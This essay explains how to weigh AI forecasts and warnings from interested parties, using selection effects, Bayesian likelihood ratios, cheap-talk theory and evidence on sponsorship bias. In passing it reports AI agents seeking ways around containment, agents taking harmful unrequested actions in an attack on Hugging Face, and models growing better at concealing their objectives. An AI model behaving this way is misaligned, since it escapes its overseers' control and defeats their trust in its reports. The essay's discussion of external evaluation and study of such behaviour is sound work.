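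OpenAI has partly kept a promise that could embarrass it. In September Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. Still, four months is a great improvement on the six days that OpenAI allowed the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

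### What a sacrifice can show

People with nothing to sell have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out to be false. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their property or left their crops unharvested because they expected Christ to return on 22 October.

Kokotajlo's and Coxon's decisions similarly make it hard to maintain that the researchers who warn of catastrophe are just promoting their employers. But the decisions can't show that catastrophe is likely. Whether the warnings are sound depends on what the researchers know and how well they reason from it, and people who give up a great deal for their beliefs can still reason badly.

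A sacrifice is more informative when the person changed their mind after seeing something that outsiders can't see. The Chinese blog post *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of frontier companies. Coxon said that his work had at first felt like any other mathematical research. Shortly before he left, he looked at what the next models should be able to do and thought that he might really be afraid of them. This suggests that something he learned at work affected him, although he was reacting to a forecast. It is also hard to know how many colleagues found the same forecasts reassuring, because feeling reassured doesn't usually lead people to resign and speak publicly.

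### Why believers end up in the same companies

Frontier companies attract people who already expect powerful AI. Suppose one AI researcher in ten expects superintelligence soon, and these researchers are five times as likely as others to join a frontier company. They would make up about 36% of its new researchers before any of them had seen an unreleased model. A journalist who found that over a third of the new researchers expected superintelligence soon might conclude that they had learned something inside the company, when the figure reflected only who had joined.

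The effect is clearest for (a) and (b), because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to spend a career on it. For (c), selection works in both directions. According to 不懂经, some of the eight former employees joined because they thought AI was dangerous, and later lost trust in the people running the companies. Others who fear AI refuse to work on it, or leave.

Selection also happens between companies. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He says that many people at OpenAI haven't fully absorbed what is at stake, but that people at Anthropic understand it well. If he is right, financial interest can't explain the difference, because staff at both companies stood to gain from a rising share price. It is easier to explain if worried people prefer to work at Anthropic.

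Many of these people also learned the argument from the same sources. Transformer reports that prominent researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. Coxon spent part of his twenties among London's "rationalists", a community that grew up largely around those writings. If one book convinced a dozen people, an error in it could have misled them all, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen people who reached the conclusion separately. The same is true of critics who repeat one another's claim that warnings of doom are a sales pitch.

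Speaking out can bring rewards as well. Coxon's post had received more than 115 million views when Mills interviewed him the next day. Kokotajlo is far better known as a forecaster than he was at OpenAI, and other former employees have founded organisations that audit AI companies. Wiblin wants more people to hold the companies to account, and in his title he calls this "a real job now". These careers probably pay much less than shares in a company worth over $1 trillion, but money isn't the only thing people want. The reputation of someone who resigns with a warning also depends on the danger being real.

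Some supporters of faster AI development go further and consider Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the largest companies. Coxon says he made the decision to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, Hindustan Times reports. Researchers at non-profits, some with funders connected to effective altruism, quickly spread his message. That is coordination of a sort, but any campaigner would share a statement they agreed with. The sharing explains why his post reached so many people but doesn't settle whether he was right.

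Palisade's interviews with staff from frontier companies involved selection at nearly every stage. Palisade approached people it knew, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree, according to SMARTmania. It recorded 22 conversations and initially published 12. Palisade is not neutral either. Palisade Research's *About Palisade* states that one of its aims is to "slow potentially dangerous research", and the organisation's *Help keep AI under human control* mentions that it helped Soares prepare for interviews about his book. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, has led Palisade.

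The interviews therefore can't show what share of staff are afraid, but they show how some of them reason. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He stays because he believes his work reduces the risk and the companies would carry on without him. That belief is convenient for anyone with a good salary, though it could still be true. His colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers they should absolutely distrust what she says because the company pays her, as Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports. Her candour is attractive, but viewers still can't tell how far her salary has affected her opinion.

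### Who counts as an expert?

Sceptics complain that journalists treat anyone who builds AI as an authority on where it will lead. Prospect calls Coxon a junior researcher and laments that so few people asked what his and Hubinger's claims were based on. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". It says that people from the industry meet with awe whether they promise paradise or predict doom, while journalists ignore critics or label them sceptics. Marx also doubts that people in the industry are "the most trustworthy narrators" of where the technology is going.

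Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. Hinton, for example, wrongly expected AI to make radiologists obsolete. Prospect also notes that very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious, a question they know more about than he does. Bender says that society needs many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. Robinson, from inside OpenAI, similarly asks for people who have kept aircraft and reactors safe.

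The complaint is a less convincing reason to dismiss the danger, because people outside the frontier companies also take it seriously. The median estimate was 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey, and the expert panel's median was also 10% if progress is rapid, though the two questions covered different catastrophes. Most of the respondents work outside those companies, and both groups answered before Coxon resigned. Their estimates are uncertain, and some of them share the insiders' reading and assumptions. But a journalist could have found plenty of researchers who took (c) seriously without ever speaking to anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI.

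Who counts as an expert also depends on the claim. Company researchers know most about what unreleased models can do, which matters for (a) and for the near future in (b). Economists know more about how quickly businesses adopt new machines. Whether people could keep control of a superintelligence is partly a question about computer security, institutions and politics, and nobody has experience of one. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" would neglect the technology that already exists. His expertise is relevant to what regulators can manage, but it gives him no special knowledge of whether that future is a fantasy.

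In *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a Talking Points Memo writer who doubts both the promises and the prophecies about AI says he had been looking for someone who knew the companies from inside but did not share their outlook. He decides that Robinson comes close. Robinson joined OpenAI as a sceptic and now says he can't be sure that the arguments about catastrophe are wrong. The writer wonders whether Robinson absorbed some of his colleagues' assumptions during his three years there, which is a fair worry about anyone who has been close enough to see the evidence.

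He also thinks saying that AI "went rogue" makes no more sense than saying it of paint that dries badly because somebody chose the wrong kind. He is right that developers don't fully know what they have trained their models to do. But paint doesn't search for a way around whatever contains it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Still, he reaches much the same practical conclusion as Robinson. He doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea, but considers it reckless to keep making unpredictable systems more powerful and wants governments to regulate them as strictly as aviation or nuclear power.

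## How should claims from interested parties be weighed?

A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it can make the statement almost worthless as evidence, because somebody with a strong enough motive would have said it whether or not it was true.

### Is it a fallacy to ask who benefits?

Philosophers call accepting or rejecting a belief only because of where it came from the *genetic fallacy*. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco industry brought this up decades later, as Western countries considered smoking bans. It was a bad argument, because the evidence against smoking doesn't depend on anybody's politics. It would be just as bad to argue that machines can't surpass people because OpenAI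 would profit if investors thought they could.

Boudry nevertheless thinks the usual warning against the fallacy goes too far. In his view, the origin of a belief is irrelevant only when there is strong independent evidence for the belief. Suppose a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution. The CIA could still be listening, but you will stop taking his word for it because he would believe it either way.

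Only some claims about AI have independent evidence. Mathematicians can check OpenAI's proofs, so its reasons for publishing them hardly matter. Nobody can check a date for AGI or a probability of extinction in this way, and readers often have little to go on except the word of people who have thought about the question. It is then reasonable to ask what made those people believe their claims.

A suspicious motive isn't evidence that a claim is false. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) distinguishes unreliable sources from "anti-reliable" ones, which are wrong more often than right. A magic eight-ball is unreliable because it answers at random, but it still gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so its "yes" is no reason to believe "no". People who say "the companies claim that AGI is close, so it must be far away" are treating executives as anti-reliable.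 That would be justified only if executives were more likely to say AGI is close when it isn't than when it is, and nobody has shown this.

### Putting numbers on a motive

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a statement should change someone's mind. In its odds form:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 means the statement is not evidence for or against the claim.

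Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AGI will arrive early, by some agreed definition and date. An AI executive then predicts that it will. The reader thinks an executive would make this prediction with probability 0.9 if early AGI were coming and 0.7 if it weren't, because the prediction pleases investors in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, so the reader's odds rise to 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%.

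| Statement | Probability if early AGI is coming | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance of early AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive predicts early AGI | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 12.5% |
| An executive declines to predict it | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| A lifelong sceptic predicts it | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |

The sceptic in the table is less likely than the executive to predict early AGI even if it is coming, but his prediction is much stronger evidence because he would hardly ever make it if it were false. The second row follows from the first. If executives nearly always promise early AGI, an executive's refusal to do so is considerable evidence against it.

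The results depend heavily on the probability in the middle column. A reader who thinks executives would predict early AGI only half the time if it weren't coming should move from 10% to about 17%, not 12.5%. Two people can therefore hear the same executive and reasonably change their minds by different amounts. Writing down the numbers at least lets them see that they disagree about how executives behave rather than about what machines will do.

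If five executives made the prediction independently, the reader could multiply their five ratios together to get about 3.5, which would raise the chance of early AGI from 10% to about 28%. But the executives compete for the same investors, and none wants to sound less ambitious than the others. Suppose that once one has predicted early AGI, each of the others does the same with probability 0.95 if it is coming and 0.93 if it isn't. All five predictions together would then raise the chance only to about 13.5%.

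In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers agree with him, their agreement is no further evidence, because they would agree whether he was right or wrong. The same is true when agreement isn't automatic. If a second person has a 40% chance of agreeing with the first whether the claim is true or false, the second opinion adds no evidence.

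A second opinion counts when the person giving it could have avoided the first person's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the belief separately, as when METR runs its own tests on a company's model. Or they may have started from the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first person had missed, and found that the reasons still held. Someone who only repeats a company's forecast, or a critic's dismissal of it, has done neither.

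### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a speaker who knows more than the listeners but has different interests can use cheap talk to convey only which rough category the truth falls into. The categories can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer.

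A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose AGI will arrive at some point in the next 40 years, with every date equally likely. An executive knows the date and wants investors to plan as if it were four years earlier. The investors know this. If he gave exact dates and they believed him, he would subtract four years from the true date. They would learn to add the four years back, and he would then have to subtract more, so they could not believe any exact date he gave.

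A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the executive uses only two messages, "within 28 years" and "later than that". Investors plan for the middle of whichever range they hear, which is 14 years away for the first message and 34 for the second. If the true date is exactly 28 years away, he wants them to plan for 24, which is ten years from either, so he doesn't care which message he sends. He prefers the first message if AGI is coming sooner than that and the second if it is coming later, so he has no reason to lie. He could credibly distinguish three periods if his bias were two years instead of four, but he could tell investors nothing credible about the date if it were ten years or more.

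When AGI is further away, the executive in this model wants investors to plan for a later date. Some executives may instead want investors to expect it as soon as possible, whatever the facts. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, when a speaker's preferences don't depend on the truth, listeners can learn something only if the speaker is indifferent between all the messages he might send. An executive who always gains from an earlier date is never indifferent, so investors learn nothing from the date he gives. People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the players' interests diverged.

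Alexandr Wang's announcement in autumn 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" is very weak evidence that it is. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave no date that could prove him wrong, and his company was spending enormous sums on the assumption that he was right. He may be right, but he would very probably have said the same thing even if he weren't.

Not all corporate statements are cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it, so listeners can learn from what is missing. If a company publishes its model's scores on seven well-known tests and leaves out an eighth that it could easily have run, the eighth score was probably bad. OpenAI's mathematical proofs are near this end of the range. Anthropic's prospectus is somewhere in the middle, because investors can sue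 over false statements in it but can't easily prove that a forecast was insincere.

### Costly signals

An action can be more convincing than a statement if it would be a bad idea for someone who was bluffing. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. Employers can infer from a degree that a person is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth the trouble. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because a degree that was equally hard for everyone would show only who wanted the job.

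OpenAI recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns. Holding back a model it was confident in would have cost the company a lot of revenue and gained it little except a reputation for caution, so the decision is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI had real doubts about this model. Outsiders can't rule out that the model was disappointing in some ordinary way and that safety was a more dignified excuse.

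But a costly signal is evidence only for a claim that would justify its cost. OpenAI also had business reasons to hold the model back, so the likelihood ratio for claim (c), loss of control or extinction, is much closer to 1.

### Statements against interest

American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they admit some statements that damaged the person who made them. The reasoning is that people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

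According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected*, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's employees on 2 July 2026 that AI agents had not progressed as quickly as he expected, in a year when the company planned to spend up to $145 billion on infrastructure. A chief executive who has staked that much on AI has a strong incentive to say that it is going well. If agents had been meeting his expectations, he would almost certainly have said so.

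His remark still needs careful interpretation. He was comparing agents with his own expectations, which may have been so high that agents could improve quickly and still disappoint him. He may also have been describing Meta's difficulties more than the industry's. Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations* reports that he also admitted that a recent reorganisation had gone less smoothly than planned, and said that benefits might appear in three to six months. The remark was therefore not wholly against his interest, since slow technology is a more comfortable explanation for a difficult reorganisation than bad management. His promise of benefits deserves no more trust than any other executive's.

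OpenAI's admission that its "automated research intern" often needed human help is a clearer example, because outsiders could not have found this out themselves.

People can easily put too much trust in admissions that go against the speaker's interests. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control although it costs her donations. People might admire her courage, but it doesn't show that her position is correct. Someone who makes such an admission probably believes it, but can still be mistaken. A small admission can also make a larger claim more persuasive, as Hovland's experiments with soldiers suggest.

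### How large is the bias where researchers have measured it?

Nobody has measured how much money distorts forecasts of AGI, because the forecasts haven't come due. Medicine and finance have much better data.

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a margin of error from 1.17 to 1.37. At that rate, if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

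The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checklists of scientific quality, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues infer that the bias enters in ways the checklists miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak competitor and still run the trial flawlessly. AI companies have similar choices, such as which settings to use when they test a model on ARC-AGI-3.

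How much to discount a sponsored study depends on how much more sponsorship helps false claims than true ones, so a ratio of 1.27 doesn't by itself justify a discount of about a fifth. Suppose that independent trials favour 70% of drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, so a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If sponsorship makes favourable results 1.27 times as common for both kinds of drug, the likelihood ratio is still 3.5 and a reader needn't discount the result. Now suppose that half of all drugs work and that sponsorship helps only the useless ones. To produce the same overall increase, about 44% of the useless drugs would have to get favourable results, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.6.

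Bias may be larger where researchers have more freedom to choose their assumptions. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Such studies depend on assumptions about costs and benefits, and AGI forecasts are more like them than like clinical trials.

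In finance, researchers can compare opinions with what happened afterwards. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank, the underwriter, manages the sale and may also employ analysts who advise the public on which shares to buy. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the first month that underwriters' analysts were allowed to comment, they issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other banks.

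| Average return on shares with a "buy" recommendation, compared with companies of similar size | From the underwriter's analyst | From another bank's analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to 12 months later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

In this case, inside knowledge didn't make up for the conflict of interest, even though the underwriters' banks had examined the companies closely before the sale. People inside AI companies also appeal to inside knowledge when they say that they have seen models that outsiders haven't. Lack of skill doesn't explain the underwriters' results, since 12 of 14 major banks did worse when they recommended their own clients than when they recommended other companies.

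Investors had money at stake and knew about the conflict, yet they seem to have reacted only a little less to the underwriters' advice, and the difference over the three days wasn't statistically clear. Given the gap of 18 percentage points a year later, they should have reacted far less. Readers who are sure they already allow for hype from AI companies may be allowing for too little.

*Conflict or Credibility* argues instead that these conflicts were good for the market. Companies are reluctant to put good news in a prospectus because investors can sue over anything in it, so favourable research from the underwriter could convey that news. The poor returns on the recommended shares are hard to reconcile with this argument, but its reasoning does apply to AI. A reader who considered only Anthropic's prospectus, and ignored Dario Amodei's blunter statements elsewhere, would miss some of what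 the company's leaders believe.

We can infer the likely direction of bias in AI forecasts from the medical and financial evidence, but very little about its size. It is reasonable to expect people with a large stake in AI to lean towards early dates, even if they are competent and sincere, but it would be wrong to divide an executive's probability by 1.27. With drug trials and share prices, it is also clear which outcome favours the interested party, whereas a warning of extinction could help or hurt an AI company. The evidence is therefore a better guide to claims (a) and (b), that machines will surpass people and do so soon, than to claim (c).

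### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Goldman asks how a non-expert can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track records. The table applies these to the question of whether machines will surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by about 2035. Amodei is the executive, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is the academic and Gary Marcus is the critic. The superforecasters appear as a group because most of them are anonymous.

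| Test | Amodei | Narayanan | Superforecasters | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Detailed essays, but much of the evidence is private | Public, and partly checkable against business adoption | Mostly known through their numbers | Public, and partly checkable against new models' errors |
| Agreement | Other AI executives, who share his motive | Many academics doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI | Their median of 2047 is close to the expert panel's 2050 | LeCun also doubts language models, for different reasons |
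| Credentials | Led research at OpenAI | Professor of computer science at Princeton | Measured accuracy, mostly on other subjects | Cognitive scientist who has long studied neural networks |
| Interests | Very large, towards early dates | A reputation for scepticism | Small | Readers who want scepticism |
| Track record | At least one prominent prediction came due and failed | Few dated predictions | Good in general, but far too low on AI in 2022 | Errors have persisted, but reliability has improved |

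Nobody passes every test. The superforecasters have the least to gain, but they also made the best-documented mistake about AI. Amodei probably knows the most about the next models, but readers can't check what he knows.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because people can check a prediction later even if they could never have made it. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to tell. Nobody can yet use that prediction, or a forecast for 2035, to judge the forecaster. Predictions about next year's models are more useful, although getting those right is only weak evidence that someone can predict ten years ahead.

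Readers who can't follow a technical argument can still watch how each side handles objections. If one expert repeatedly answers the other's points and gets no answer to her own, Goldman counts that as some evidence that she knows more. Readers can apply this test to Katja Grace's replies to critics of the AI Impacts surveys, since she addresses the objections one at a time and some of her answers are plainly better than others. But chief executives get a lot of practice at debating, and Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show such practice.

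In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi draws on psychological research to argue that experts are prone to much the same errors of judgement as other people. A professor who has doubted AI for twenty years may find it as hard to notice contrary evidence as an executive with shares in an AI company.

### A procedure for the next headline

These ideas can be put in an order that saves effort, because the early steps sometimes make the later ones unnecessary.

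1. Work out exactly what the claim is, including the milestone, the date and whether it concerns (a), (b) or (c).
2. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word. If it is strong, judge the claim on that and ignore the motive.
3. If it isn't, ask how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were false. Consider what the statement cost them, and whether anyone could catch them in a lie.
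4. Count the people who reached the same view separately, not the people who repeat it.
5. Check how the speaker's earlier predictions on similar questions turned out.
6. Start from what you believed before the headline and move by as much as steps 3 to 5 justify.

CBS News' September 2026 headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, is a good test case. The researcher is Evan Hubinger, and his claim is a strict version of (c) because it covers only literal extinction within the next decade.

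Some independent evidence is relevant, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that agents can take harmful actions nobody asked for. But the attack doesn't establish a probability of extinction, so Hubinger's own judgement matters.

He had little to gain from saying this weeks before Anthropic offered shares, so he very probably means it. But he might believe it even if the danger were small, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. For illustration, suppose a person in his position would give such a warning with probability 0.5 if extinction were coming and 0.35 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.4.

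Coxon's similar warning adds little to Hubinger's, since both worked at the same company, where many people learned the argument from the same writers. The AI Impacts respondents are more independent, but they answered a broader question with no ten-year limit.

No one can have a track record on human extinction, but Hubinger has one on a related subject. He was the lead author of the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which described how a trained model might hide its real objectives. Anthropic now reports in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing theirs. That counts somewhat in his favour, although a warning that something might happen is easier to get right than a forecast with a date.

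With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, a reader who gave extinction within ten years a 3% chance before seeing the headline should now give it about 4%. One who started at 20% should move to about 26%. Neither has a reason to adopt Hubinger's figure. Both should raise their estimates much more if he publishes the measurements that worry him and a tester such as METR can repeat them.
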